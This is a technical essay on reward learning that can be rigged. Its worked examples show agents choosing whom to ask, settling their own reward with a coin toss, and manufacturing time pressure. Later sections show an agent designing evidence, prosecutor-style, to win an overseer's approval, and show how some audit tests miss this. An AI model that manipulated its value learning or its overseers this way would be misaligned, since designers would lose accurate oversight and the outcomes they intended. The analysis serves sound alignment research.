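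According to the post, the robot will ask the infant. We can calculate the values from its companion post, where cooking the pizzas is worth 1, washing up a mud splatter is worth ½, and each active turn reduces the reward by 1/20. Asking the infant and then doing the chore takes three turns, for an average of (0.85 + 0.35)/2 = 0.60. Asking the adult takes five turns and averages 0.50. If the adult's wishes define the intended reward, the infant names the wrong chore half the time, and the robot then gets −0.15. The intended value of asking the infant is therefore ½ × 0.60 + ½ × (−0.15) = 0.225.

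On these figures, the robot could get the same nominal value by asking nobody and doing both chores, which also takes three turns and is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ − 0.15 = 0.60. For this plan, though, the intended value is also 0.60, because one of the two chores is always the right one.

| World | Policy | Nominal value | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Go straight for the money | 4.9 | 4.9 |
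| Parents | Ask the father (nearer) | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| Parents | Ask the mother | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Robot | Do both chores, ask nobody | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Robot | Ask the infant (nearer) | 0.60 | 0.225 |
| Robot | Ask the adult | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As with the child, this depends on the prior. If the robot had overheard that the adult wants cooking, asking the adult would make it certain it should cook, while asking the infant could still lead to either task. The process would then be riggable.

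Requiring the learning process to be uninfluenceable, which is stricter than requiring it to be unriggable, would not exclude the infant either. The post points out that "ask the infant", a rule that counts only the infant's answer, is uninfluenceable, because what the infant would say is a fact about the environment that the robot only discovers. The designers therefore still have to specify the right person to ask.

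### Whether the father is as good as the mother

One could object that the agent in the grid did nothing wrong, because it followed the designers' rule of accepting whichever parent answers first. The mother's answer counts as correct only because the researchers chose a default route that leads to her. If the default route had led to the father, the agent's intended value would have been 5.2 and nobody would have lost anything.

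This is right as a point about the formalism, and *Learning and manipulating learning* accepts a similar point about its two guards, one truthful and the other a liar. If an agent asks one of them at random, takes the answer as the truth, and hears "cake", it learns that either this guard is truthful and people prefer cake, or he is a liar and people prefer death. The post counts this as proper learning, although the agent hasn't learned what people wanted.

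But designers usually tell an agent to ask a parent because they expect the answer to indicate something else, such as which career would suit the child. If the father is a worse guide to this, the rule has left out something that matters to them, and the harm is the resulting loss in the reward they intended. There would be no harm only if the designers were content with either career whenever the parents disagree. Both careers would then receive the intended reward in those cases, and the −0.3 would disappear from the calculation.

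Rohin Shah, reviewing the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, also blamed the update rule. In his example, Alice has a definite preference for apples, and a robot infers what she likes from what she eats. Because apples are easier for it to grasp, the robot throws away the bananas, watches her eat an apple, and concludes that she likes apples. Its update rule doesn't account for the fact that she had no choice. Shah's robot is rigging its learning and the agent in the grid is not, but the agent's rule has the same kind of error, because it accepts the first answer regardless of who gave it.

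### Learners that weigh their teachers

An agent can choose its sources and still learn well if its update rule takes their reliability into account. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, study an agent that at each step either acts or pays to ask one of several teachers which of two items is better. A teacher with rationality $\beta$ prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

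$$\Pr(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\beta U(i)}}{e^{\beta U(i)} + e^{\beta U(j)}},$$

where $U$ is the hidden utility that the agent is trying to learn. A teacher with $\beta = 0$ picks at random. Both answers then have probability one half whatever $U$ is, so hearing one changes nothing. If the household robot treated the infant as a teacher of this kind, it would come away as uncertain as before and have wasted two turns.

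A less accurate teacher can be more useful than a more accurate one. In one of the paper's examples, a system that recommends conferences to a student has to find out whether application papers have a relevance of 8 or 6. Benchmark papers have a relevance of 5. A professor with $\beta = 50$ is practically certain to prefer the application paper in both cases, so the answer doesn't help the system tell them apart. By the formula, a professor with $\beta = 0.01$ prefers it 50.75% of the time if its relevance is 8 and 50.25% if it is 6. With enough questions, the system can detect this difference.

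Freedman and colleagues ran their agent on 20 such recommendation tasks, 25 times each. The agent learnt the utilities more accurately and earned more reward when it could choose its teacher than when each question went to a random teacher. With random teachers, it typically failed to find the best conference. Taking the choice away from the agent would prevent it from favouring the father, but in a setting like this one the agent would also learn less well.

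This protection depends on the agent using accurate reliabilities for the teachers. If it mistakenly gives the infant a high $\beta$, the infant's answer again makes the agent nearly certain. The model also assumes that all teachers share one utility function and differ only in how reliably they report it, so it doesn't cover parents who disagree because they want different things for the child.

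### When order matters

A learner that applies Bayes's rule to all of its evidence reaches the same result in any order. Its belief in an environment is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of each observation in that environment, and the order of the factors doesn't affect a product. Suppose three advisers each report correctly, with probability 80%, whether the owner wants cooking or washing, and their answers would be "cook", "wash" and "wash". Each answer multiplies the odds by 4 in its own favour. Starting from even odds, the agent ends at 4 to 1 for washing, a probability of 0.8, whoever speaks first. (This assumes that no answer depends on what the agent asked earlier.)

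The order of asking matters when the first answer is final, as it is for the child. With four equally likely combinations of answers, the parents disagree half the time, and in those cases the order determines the child's reward function.

When the agent may ask only some of the questions, its choice of questions can also decide the outcome. An agent limited to two of the three advisers ends evenly split if it asks the first and second, but gives washing a probability of 16/17, about 0.94, if it asks the second and third. An agent that doesn't know the answers beforehand can't exploit this, because its average later belief is the same for every pair. But when the questions are about different things, the agent also chooses what to remain ignorant of. It will ask the questions whose answers add most to its nominal value.

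A penalty for asking questions affects that choice. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) studies web agents that gather a user's preferences for use in later tasks. For example, an agent booking a hotel might ask about airline seats because it expects to book a flight later. When the researchers removed the penalty for asking from the agent's objective, the agent asked 1.79 times as many questions. Removing a term for privacy risk raised the measured risk of the user's disclosures from 0.058 to 0.092.

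The order of questions also matters when early answers determine later questions. Suppose an agent looks for a person's favourite of three options by asking them to compare two, and then to compare the winner with the third. Someone with consistent preferences will pick the same favourite in any order. But if the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the option left out of the first comparison always wins. If the agent starts with A and B, for instance, A wins and then loses to C.

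Suppose there is a 10% chance that the person's preferences are circular, and that otherwise each option is equally likely to be the favourite. An option in the first comparison then wins 30% of the time, while one that the agent holds back wins 40%. An agent that finds A easiest to satisfy will hold A back. This moves the average, so the knockout is riggable and the condition rightly rules it out. But if designers check the process assuming that people are consistent, it will pass.

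Language models that conduct interviews choose their questions in this step-by-step way. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) simulates 100-step interviews about controversial topics. The model repeatedly chooses a hypothesis about the participant to test, and each test succeeds half the time. The simulation is meant to show how a model's preferences among questions affect the breadth and depth of the interview, and how earlier results change later choices.

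An agent that has already heard every answer may still be able to exploit their order if its update rule is not Bayesian. Armstrong warned in an early post, *Proper value learning through indifference*, that an agent could steer its values simply by choosing the order in which it processes evidence. For example, a rule might move the credence in cooking halfway toward 1 after "cook" and halfway toward 0 after "wash". Starting from 0.5, "cook" followed by "wash" gives 0.75 and then 0.375, while the reverse order gives 0.25 and then 0.625. An agent with both answers in memory can pick the order that gives the result it prefers. Armstrong thought this would be hard to detect, because a smart agent might understand the effects of its own updating better than its programmers do.

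### How and when the agent asks

In the cases so far, each person already had an answer, and the agent only decided whether to hear it. Real answers also depend on the timing and wording of the question. Armstrong (2020), in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, supposes that people would refuse heroin if an AI asked before giving them any, but would accept it if the AI asked afterward. He adds that a different wording could reverse either answer.

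Bayesian updating doesn't solve this, because the learner still needs an assumption about what each answer means. If it assumes that people know their own reward function and report it, it has to find a function that explains both answers. One such function rewards heroin use in people who have been forced to take it and abstinence in everyone else. A learner that finds this function plausible may conclude that it should force heroin on people. Shah replied that he had meant only that an agent acting optimally under a fixed prior would not rig its learning relative to that prior. He agreed that a bad prior or update rule could still lead to bad behaviour.

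Experimental evidence indicates that how people are asked changes their answers even when the underlying reward stays fixed. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people how a delivery game is scored, then had them compare pairs of short clips of play. One can judge a clip by the points it earns or by its regret, which is how far the play falls short of the best possible. The researchers showed one group the points and another the regret, without telling either group to use the number, and showed a third group neither.

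Each number significantly shifted people's choices toward the matching standard (p < 0.01). When a learning algorithm assumed the standard that people had seen, the reward function it learned from their choices led to near-optimal play more often than one learned from the third group's choices. Training people to use one standard also changed their choices. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings but not others.

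Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to make the data fit the algorithm better, and succeeded in most of their tests. An agent that controls its own questions could use the same methods for other purposes, and unriggability would only partly restrain it. Suppose two wordings each get the answer "cook" from half of all owners, but from different halves. If the agent can't tell which half its owner belongs to, unriggability permits it to switch wordings because the average answer stays the same, even though switching reverses every owner's answer.

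Language models also show order effects, which matters when a model answers in place of the person. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) finds that a model's earlier answers affect its later ones, and that the effect can vary by model, release and system prompt. It recommends testing for this before relying on models as simulated survey respondents.

### The most informative question

A reader commenting on *Reward function learning* proposed having the system ask people the most valuable series of questions. Armstrong warned that such a series might end with a person asking for a lobotomy, but the reader was not persuaded. If the system thinks it very unlikely that people want this, the question has little value and the system won't ask it. If the system is seriously unsure, people should want it to ask before it acts. If it is already confident that they want a lobotomy, the error occurred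 before any question came up. On this view, the hard problem is preventing confident false beliefs about what people want, which the reader called a problem of statistical epistemology.

This reasoning treats the answer as evidence about a preference the person already has. The agent in the grid fits the reader's middle case, because it is seriously unsure which career is right. It values going straight for the money at 4.9, and visiting the father adds 0.3 to that, while visiting the mother adds 0.1. If it follows the reader's rule and asks the most valuable question, it visits the father, which lowers the intended value by 2.45. Visiting the mother would have raised the intended value by 0.1. The rule picks the right question only if the learner already knows how much each answer is worth as evidence.

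A system could instead rank questions by how much it expects to learn from them, without regard to reward. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) shows a person two possible movements and asks which is better. It chooses the pair whose answer it expects to most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. This removes the incentive to look for answers that are easy to satisfy. But under a rule that accepts the first answer, asking the mother, the father or the infant would score the same, since each answer would take the agent from an even split to certainty. For the same reason, a question that gives someone a firm new preference can score as well as one that reveals a preference they already had.

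The reader also proposed keeping the part of the system that learns values separate from the part that acts. People would read descriptions of possible worlds and rate how good those worlds are, and a statistical model would learn to predict the ratings. Its output would depend only on those ratings, just as Netflix can't use someone's Blockbuster rental history unless it has the data. The system wouldn't need to forecast how people's values might change, because it could act on its best current guess and stay open to correction.

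This separation would stop the acting part from rewriting the value estimates directly. But in the reader's proposal, the system also decides which worlds people label, so it selects its own training data. The reader thought the danger was serious only if the agent models how its actions affect the feedback it gets, and expected designers could easily keep this knowledge out of the part that picks the questions.

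Some designers now want agents to affect people's preferences on purpose. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should elicit users' preferences and also help users construct them. A user who is still forming a preference has no earlier answer to check the later one against.

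## Settling the question early by chance, or putting it off

When only one person can answer, an agent cannot choose whom to ask, but it may still control when the question is settled. If the person is slow to reply, the agent can settle the question some other way first. It can also leave the question open and decide how much to do in the meantime.

### A coin in place of an answer

Armstrong described an agent of this kind in 2017. A household robot's owner hasn't yet decided whether to tell it to tidy or to cook, and the robot assigns equal probability to each. The robot can wait, or it can randomise its own reward by tossing a fair coin and adopting whichever task comes up. Tossing the coin immediately removes its uncertainty about its reward function.

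The toss moves the robot's credence in tidying from ½ to 0 or 1 with equal chances, so it satisfies conservation, as the infant's random answer does. Waiting for the owner changes the credence in the same way, so a learning process that accepts the coin's result is unriggable.

The coin's odds have to match the robot's beliefs about the owner. If the owner were 80% likely to say "tidy", a fair coin would lower the expected probability of tidying from 0.8 to 0.5, and the process would be riggable. A hint from the owner halfway through the wait can have the same effect.

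Suppose the right task gives a reward of 10 and the wrong one 0, and each step before the robot starts work reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The owner decides at step 5, and the coin toss takes one step. Waiting has a nominal and an intended value of 10 − 5 = 5. Tossing has a nominal value of 10 − 1 = 9, but the coin agrees with the owner's eventual choice only half the time, so the intended value of tossing is ½ × 10 − 1 = 4.

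The robot could also pick a task at once and leave the question open. That takes no steps and has an even chance of being right, so it is worth 5 by both measures. For the owner, tossing the coin gives the same even chance but wastes a step. The toss raises the nominal value only because the robot ends up certain that it is doing the right task.

| Policy | Expectation term | Covariance term | Nominal value | Intended value |
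|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the owner | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Toss a coin | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Pick a task at once | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The covariance term is the same for waiting and tossing, because in both cases the robot becomes certain of one function and does the matching task. Tossing is better by the four steps it saves. If we replace the robot's final probabilities with the owner's actual choice, the coin is independent of that choice, so its covariance drops to zero, leaving only the 4. In the chess example, the same substitution made the covariance negative.

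The robot will toss the coin whenever the owner needs more than one step, however small the penalty per step. If the penalty is 0.01, tossing has a nominal value of 9.99 and waiting has a nominal value of 9.95. The intended value of tossing is only 4.99, so the designers lose almost five points for a nominal gain of 0.04. Tossing does the most harm when the penalty is small. With a penalty of 1 per step, the designers themselves would prefer that the robot guess rather than wait seven steps for the owner.

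*Uninfluenceable agents* attributes this kind of randomising to a real learning process that is "slow or incomplete". Incompleteness alone is enough to cause it. Suppose the owner replies after one step, but so vaguely that the robot is only 80% sure what they meant. Following the reply is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. Flipping the coin also takes one step but leaves no doubt, so its nominal value is still 9.

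### Why the coin tells the robot nothing

The post reduces the case to a very small environment. From a single starting state, the agent either waits for a person or flips a coin. Each action produces feedback of 0 or 1 with equal odds, so there are four complete histories. The post then compares a person-only learning process, which counts feedback only from the person, with an either-action process, which also counts feedback from the coin.

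The person-only process is uninfluenceable. A robot that tosses the coin under this process remains evenly split between its tasks, so tossing has a nominal value of 4 and the robot has no reason to do it. The either-action process is influenceable. Seeing why requires asking what the person would have said in a run where the robot tossed the coin instead.

*Counterfactuals on POMDP*, a technical note on environments whose full state the agent may not see, works this out for two environments. In the original environment, after the coin shows 1, the chance that the person would have answered 0 is still 0.5. In the second, one hidden starting fact fixes both results, so the coin and the person always agree and that chance is zero. Tossing the coin would then be a quick way to find out what the person wants, and the either-action process would be uninfluenceable.

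Two environments are counterfactually equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything that would have happened had the agent acted differently. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) showed that any such environment is counterfactually equivalent, over a finite number of turns, to a deterministic one. For the robot, the deterministic version has two independent hidden facts, what the owner will say and how the coin will land. In a quarter of cases, the owner would say "tidy" and the coin would land on "cook". The either-action process would have to assign both reward functions to that one environment, which is the same contradiction that made the child with disagreeing parents influenceable.

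The environment where the coin and the owner always agree gives all four histories the same probabilities as the original environment. In each run the agent either waits or tosses, so it cannot learn from any number of past records whether the coin is a good guide. If the coin agrees with the owner with probability $q$, tossing has an intended value of $10q - 1$, which beats waiting only when $q$ is above 0.6, whereas its nominal value is 9 for any $q$.

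As with the infant, the designers have to supply the reason for preferring the person's answer to the result of a coin flip. The loss in the robot's case requires only that the designers count the owner's later choice as the correct one, and they can do so even if the owner has yet to make it. This answers the objection that an undecided owner gives the robot no fact to wait for. Commenters on *Uninfluenceable agents* disagreed over a deeper version of that objection. One argued that people's ultimate values do not exist at the start and that people construct them by reflecting over time. Another replied that the values are already implicit in the algorithm that a person's brain runs. The loss in the robot's case doesn't depend on which of them is right.

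### Acting before the answer

Now suppose the robot can't settle the question itself and only has to decide whether to act before the owner answers. It could shred a roomful of old papers, which is worth +10 if the owner wants the space and −6 if the owner wants the papers. The two are equally likely. Leaving the papers alone is worth 0.

Shredding now is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = 2. If the robot waits for a decisive answer, it will shred only when the owner wants the space, which is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, minus whatever it loses by waiting. So it waits only if that loss is below 3.

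The 3 is the expected loss that the robot avoids by waiting, a half chance of losing 6. If the owner wants the space with probability $p$, and $p$ is high enough for shredding to be better than doing nothing, waiting adds up to $6(1-p)$ to the expected reward. A robot that is 90% sure should give up no more than 0.6 in reward for the answer. A less reliable answer is worth less. If the owner's reply would leave the robot 80% sure either way, the expected reward from waiting is ½ × 6.8 + ½ × 0 = 3.4, before subtracting any reward lost by waiting, and the robot should give up at most 1.4 for the reply.

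Waiting is so valuable because the action cannot be undone. Suppose the robot could instead put the papers in storage and fetch them back, at a penalty of 1, if the owner objected. Acting now would then be worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5, and waiting would be better only if the penalty for waiting was below 0.5.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) models a situation like this as a "delayed specification assistance game". A human knows the true reward function, and an assistant learns it only after some time $t$. The human can communicate the whole function in a single turn. If the assistant can't change $t$, it controls only what it has done, and what it has made impossible, by the time it learns the function.

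When the robot waits under these conditions, it is being prudent in the ordinary sense, since the owner would make the same choice with the same information. An unriggable agent also won't avoid the question as the cake-or-death agent did. It delays asking only if asking itself has some drawback, because otherwise, by the same reasoning as in Good's theorem, getting an answer never lowers the agent's nominal value.

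The harm begins when the robot and the owner assign different penalties to delay. If the penalty for waiting is 1 for the robot but 4 for the owner, perhaps because the owner needs the room today, the robot waits. The robot counts its reward as 4, but the owner gets 1 instead of the 2 from shredding immediately. If the penalties are reversed, the robot shreds immediately and the owner gets 2 instead of 4, half the time losing papers that a short wait would have saved. The robot and the owner prefer different actions only if one penalty is above 3 and the other is below it, so smaller errors in the robot's estimate often do no damage.

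A discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, can produce the same disagreement. If the answer comes after five steps and the robot multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step, waiting is worth 5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 2.95, so it waits. With a factor of 0.8, waiting is worth about 1.64, so it shreds. A designer who chose the factor to make training easier may not have realised that it also determines whether the robot waits.

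The robot may also have created the time pressure itself. Suppose waiting would reduce the value by 1, to 4, but the robot first books a shredding van that leaves before the owner gets home. Waiting now reduces the value by 4, to 1, because it means paying for another van, so shredding at once is better, with a value of 2. The time pressure alone doesn't benefit the robot, since it lowers the value of its best option from 4 to 2. But the robot will book the early van if doing so brings a large enough separate benefit, such as a discount that is worth 2.5 under its reward function and that the owner doesn't care about. The nominal value is then 4.5 and the intended value 2. A review of only the last decision would miss the problem, because by then shredding at once was correctly preferred to waiting.

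Rules for unanswered questions can give the robot a stronger motive. If silence counted as consent, the robot could raise the expected probability of "shred" by making sure the owner answered too late, which unriggability forbids. If a fair draw at the deadline settles unanswered questions instead, the average stays at one half, so the process can be unriggable while still letting the robot have the question settled by chance. If an early deadline carries no penalty, a draw has a nominal value of 5, compared with 4 for waiting. The draw leads the robot to shred half the time, regardless of what the owner wants, so the intended value is ½ × 2 = 1.

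### What timing cannot change

Augenblick and Rabin (2021) proved in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* that the expected amount a Bayesian's beliefs move equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. This equality holds however the robot times its learning.

Let $\pi_t$ be the belief at time $t$ that some statement is true. The movement in one step is the squared change, $(\pi_{t+1} - \pi_t)^2$. The uncertainty is $\pi_t(1-\pi_t)$, as before. If we subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement and multiply out, most terms cancel:

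$$(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2 - \big[\pi_t(1-\pi_t) - \pi_{t+1}(1-\pi_{t+1})\big] = (2\pi_t - 1)(\pi_t - \pi_{t+1}).$$

By conservation of expected evidence, $\pi_{t+1}$ averages $\pi_t$ given everything known at time $t$, so the right side averages zero. Adding up the steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{fall in uncertainty}\big].$$

A question that starts at even odds and ends in certainty therefore has an expected movement of 0.25, however the answer arrives. If it arrives in one jump, the belief changes by ½ and the movement is ½² = 0.25. If a hint first moves the belief to 0.8 or 0.2, that step adds 0.09. The answer then confirms the hint 80% of the time, adding 0.04, and contradicts it 20% of the time, adding 0.64. The second step therefore adds 0.16 on average, and the total is again 0.25. The totals match only because the changes are squared.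 Without squaring, the average total is 0.5 for the single jump and 0.62 for the two steps.

The proof uses only conservation, so it also applies to the intermediate beliefs of an unriggable process with two candidate reward functions. The robot's 0.25 of movement can come early or late, in large or small pieces. If the robot never settles the question, its beliefs don't move and its uncertainty doesn't fall. The identity doesn't restrict who else sees the evidence, or prevent the agent from choosing when to stop collecting it in order to sway those observers.

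### What excess movement would reveal

Augenblick and Rabin used the identity to test whether someone updates as a Bayesian would, without knowing what evidence the person has seen. Someone whose beliefs repeatedly move more than their uncertainty falls fails the test. A single record can be enough, because a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 on a question that is eventually settled has a total movement above 2.69 at most 5% of the time. An agent whose credence in tidying went from 0.5 to 0.9 and then made four swings between 0.9 and 0.1 would already have reached 2.72.

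People fail this test. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand forecasters of geopolitical events and found 20% more movement in their beliefs than the fall in uncertainty justified. Excess movement indicates that beliefs tend to move back toward one half, which happens when people neglect what they already knew or read too much into each new signal.

Language models can fail in the same way. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose successive batches of laboratory experiments from existing datasets. Another model read their reasoning and estimated their beliefs about which ingredients belonged to the best candidate. Errors in these estimates look like changes in belief, so even a rational agent can appear to overreact. After correcting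 for this, the researchers still found that all five models changed their beliefs too much, and that beliefs moved about three times as much at the first update as at later ones.

*Martingale Score* found the opposite error in models reasoning about forecasts, contested opinions and paper reviews. Their beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. Both results violate conservation, but neither suggests that a model is steering what it learns. An auditor who found excess movement in a reward learner would first have to rule out ordinary mistakes in updating.

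People overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, as Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. These errors can also cancel, so a pooled average of the two could look Bayesian.

Some rigging would show up as excess movement. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that its task is the harder of two, and arranges to hear for certain that it is the easier one. Its belief in the harder task goes from 0.8 to 0, a movement of 0.64, while its uncertainty falls by only 0.16. But if the agent starts evenly split, the factor $2\pi_t - 1$ is zero and the test can't detect any error in that step. An agent that always arranges to hear "banker" would have a movement of 0.25 and a fall of 0.25, just like an honest learner. An auditor could catch it by averaging its final belief in "banker" over many runs, which would be 1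 instead of ½.

Delay is harder to see in a single record. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless they make a gaffe before the election. Each day without a gaffe raises an observer's belief in a win very slightly, so if the politician wins, the total movement can be close to zero even though the observer updated perfectly. A record in which an agent's beliefs hardly move is therefore no evidence that the agent is avoiding the question.

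The robot that tosses a coin passes both the movement test and the check on average final beliefs. Its belief moves from ½ to 0 or 1, its uncertainty falls by 0.25, and its final beliefs average ½ over many runs. Any other test that looks only for violations of conservation would also miss the robot, because it doesn't violate conservation. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that, in general, someone who updates correctly on signals from the wrong source will pass. They add that one can reject many such records by appending the true outcome.

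For the robot, the outcome to append is what the owner eventually says. Half the time, the robot is certain of one task and the owner names the other, so the belief jumps from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. This raises the expected movement to 0.25 + ½ × 1 = 0.75, three times the fall in uncertainty. One such contradiction is enough to show that the robot's beliefs are not Bayesian, since a Bayesian who is certain is never wrong. If the owner states a choice in each of ten runs, the chance that the coin matches all ten is 1 in 1,024.

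This check requires the owner to answer even when the robot has already acted. They should also answer before seeing what it did, because an owner who comes home to a tidy house may decide that tidying was what they wanted.

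## Shaping the spread of an overseer's beliefs and the moment evidence stops

So far the robot has acted on its own beliefs about its task. Many agents first need approval from an overseer, a person whose beliefs about the agent or its task determine what it may do. If the overseer approves a plan only above some level of confidence, a small change in her confidence matters a great deal near that level and hardly at all elsewhere. An agent that wants approval can gain by choosing which evidence she sees, even if every item is true and the average effect on her belief is zero.

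### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the standard model of this choice with a courtroom example. A prosecutor and a judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to decide correctly, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, for example which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result.

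If he doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If he investigates until no doubt remains, she convicts 30% of defendants. His best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so when the result points to guilt, she puts the probability of guilt at 30/60, exactly one half, and convicts. She convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

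Her beliefs satisfy conservation of expected evidence throughout. They end at 0.5 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4, which averages to the original 0.3.

The investigation is worthless to the judge because it only replaces 30 mistaken acquittals with 30 mistaken convictions. Good's theorem guarantees only that free information won't leave her worse off, and the prosecutor has designed the investigation so that she is no better off either. If incriminating results had left her more than 50% sure of a defendant's guilt, he could have made the investigation less strict, so that it incriminated a few more innocent people, and she would still have convicted.

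### Reading the best payoff off a curve

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that conservation is the only limit on what a sender like the prosecutor can do to a Bayesian's beliefs. Take any list of later beliefs $\mu_s$ with probabilities $\tau_s$ whose average is the prior $\mu_0$. To produce it, the sender needs evidence that takes the form $s$ in state $\omega$ with probability

$$\pi(s \mid \omega) = \frac{\mu_s(\omega)\,\tau_s}{\mu_0(\omega)}.$$

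Bayes's rule then turns $s$ back into the belief $\mu_s$. In the prosecutor's example, the formula gives the probability of an incriminating result as 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 if the defendant is guilty and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 if the defendant is innocent.

This reduces the search for the best evidence to a problem about the curve that plots the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. By spreading the belief over several points, the sender gets the weighted average of the payoffs at those points. The most the sender can get is the height of the concave envelope at the prior. The concave envelope is the lowest concave curve that never falls below the payoff curve.

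The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below one half and 1 from there on. Its envelope climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to one half, then stays flat. At a prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, the conviction rate found above. (An agent that acts alone on its own beliefs has a convex payoff curve, as with the coin, so more spread never hurts it.)

### An overseer who approves at one half

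Now suppose the judge is an overseer and the charge is a plan. The intended reward function is either $R_1$ or $R_2$, and the overseer starts with a belief of 0.3 in $R_1$. Carrying out the plan is worth 1 under $R_1$ and −1 under $R_2$, and refusing it is worth 0, so she approves when her belief in $R_1$ reaches one half. The agent's reward-learning process adopts her beliefs. If she updates correctly on facts that the agent can't change, the process is uninfluenceable.

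An agent that cares only about the learnt reward has no reason to imitate the prosecutor. His kind of investigation leads to right approvals 30% of the time and wrong ones 30%, for a total of 0. Full disclosure leads only to right approvals, for a total of 0.3.

Suppose, however, that both candidate functions also contain a bonus $b$ for getting a plan approved, perhaps because the designers trained the agent on people's approval. A wrong approval then gives the agent $b - 1$. If $b$ is below 1, the agent still discloses everything. If $b$ is above 1, it prefers the prosecutor's investigation, because its nominal value of $0.6b$ is higher than the $0.3(1+b)$ from full disclosure. With a bonus of 2, for example, the investigation is worth 1.2 and full disclosure 0.9. If the designers value only the plan itself, switching from full disclosure to the investigation lowers the intended value from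 0.3 to 0.

The strictest condition on the learning process doesn't prevent this. The bonus is the same under $R_1$ and $R_2$, so the agent can collect it by changing what the overseer does, without changing which reward function it is likely to end up with.

### When the agent wants less spread

For simplicity, suppose the bonus is so large that the agent cares only about approval. Whether it wants more or less spread in the overseer's beliefs then depends on her prior. At a prior of 0.3, it wants some spread, because she would refuse without evidence. At a prior of 0.7, she would approve without evidence, and full disclosure would lower the chance of approval from 100% to 70%. The same agent, with the same overseer, would therefore run tests on a plan with the lower prior and none on a plan with the higher one.

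Even at 0.3, maximum spread isn't best for the agent. The variance of the overseer's later beliefs is 0.21 under full disclosure and 0.06 under the prosecutor's investigation. The agent gains nothing from the extra variance under full disclosure, which would make her surer than she needs to be.

A stricter overseer gets better evidence. If she approves only when her belief reaches $t$, an agent starting from a lower prior $p$ can get approval with probability at most $p/t$, which is one third at a threshold of 0.9. Wrong approvals fall from 30% of all plans to 3.3%, and the value to her rises from 0 to 0.267, close to the 0.3 of full disclosure. But she has to hold to the threshold. If the evidence leaves her belief at 0.6, she does better by approving than refusing, and an agent that expects her to give in will supply only enough evidence to raise her belief to one half. *Information Bargaining*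 (2025) treats the relationship as a negotiation like this and attributes part of the sender's advantage to making the first proposal.

The overseer could also make her response gradual. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender discloses nothing if its payoff is concave in the receiver's belief and everything if it is convex. The overseer might, for example, control a budget that the agent wants for its own sake.

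- If she releases a share equal to the square root of her belief, the agent expects 0.55 of the budget by keeping her at 0.3 and 0.30 by informing her fully, so it stays silent.
- If the share equals her belief, it expects 0.30 either way and has no reason to mislead her or to inform her.
- If the share is the square of her belief, silence brings 0.09 and full disclosure 0.30, so the agent discloses everything.

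The last rule doesn't require knowing what the agent has found. But evidence is often inconclusive even without manipulation, and under this rule an overseer who is 90% sure would release only 81% of the budget.

### Deciding when the evidence ends

An agent that can't affect the quality of the evidence may still control the quantity. Brocas and Carrillo analysed this case in *A Theory of Influence* (2005), later published as *Influence through ignorance* (2007). In their model, a leader can request another piece of evidence at any time, free of charge, and the leader and a decision-maker see each piece simultaneously. The decision-maker acts when the leader stops requesting evidence. One example is a committee chair who can continue a discussion or call a vote.

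The leader never knows more than the decision-maker, so she learns nothing from the fact that he has stopped. He still gains by stopping at the right moment. To see how much, let a belief start at $p$, and let the leader stop as soon as it reaches some higher level $q$. Call the chance that it ever does so $r$. When the evidence ends, the belief is at least $q$ in a share $r$ of cases and at least 0 in the rest. By conservation its average is still $p$, so

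$$p \ge r\,q + (1-r)\cdot 0, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad r \le \frac{p}{q}.$$

The bound holds for any finite number of observations, so it holds in the limit too. Brocas and Carrillo give the exact chance of reaching $q$ when the leader also stops at a lower level $p_L$. It is $(p - p_L)/(q - p_L)$, which approaches $p/q$ as $p_L$ goes to zero. A leader who wants to reach $q$ should therefore continue after any run of bad news until the case is hopeless.

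For a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of one half, $p/q$ is 0.6, the same figure as for the prosecutor. The mistakes are the same too. Given that the plan is wrong, the belief reaches $q$ with probability at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q},$$

which is again 3/7. In an example that Brocas and Carrillo work out, the prior is one half and the threshold two thirds, and the leader gets his way in half of the cases where he shouldn't.

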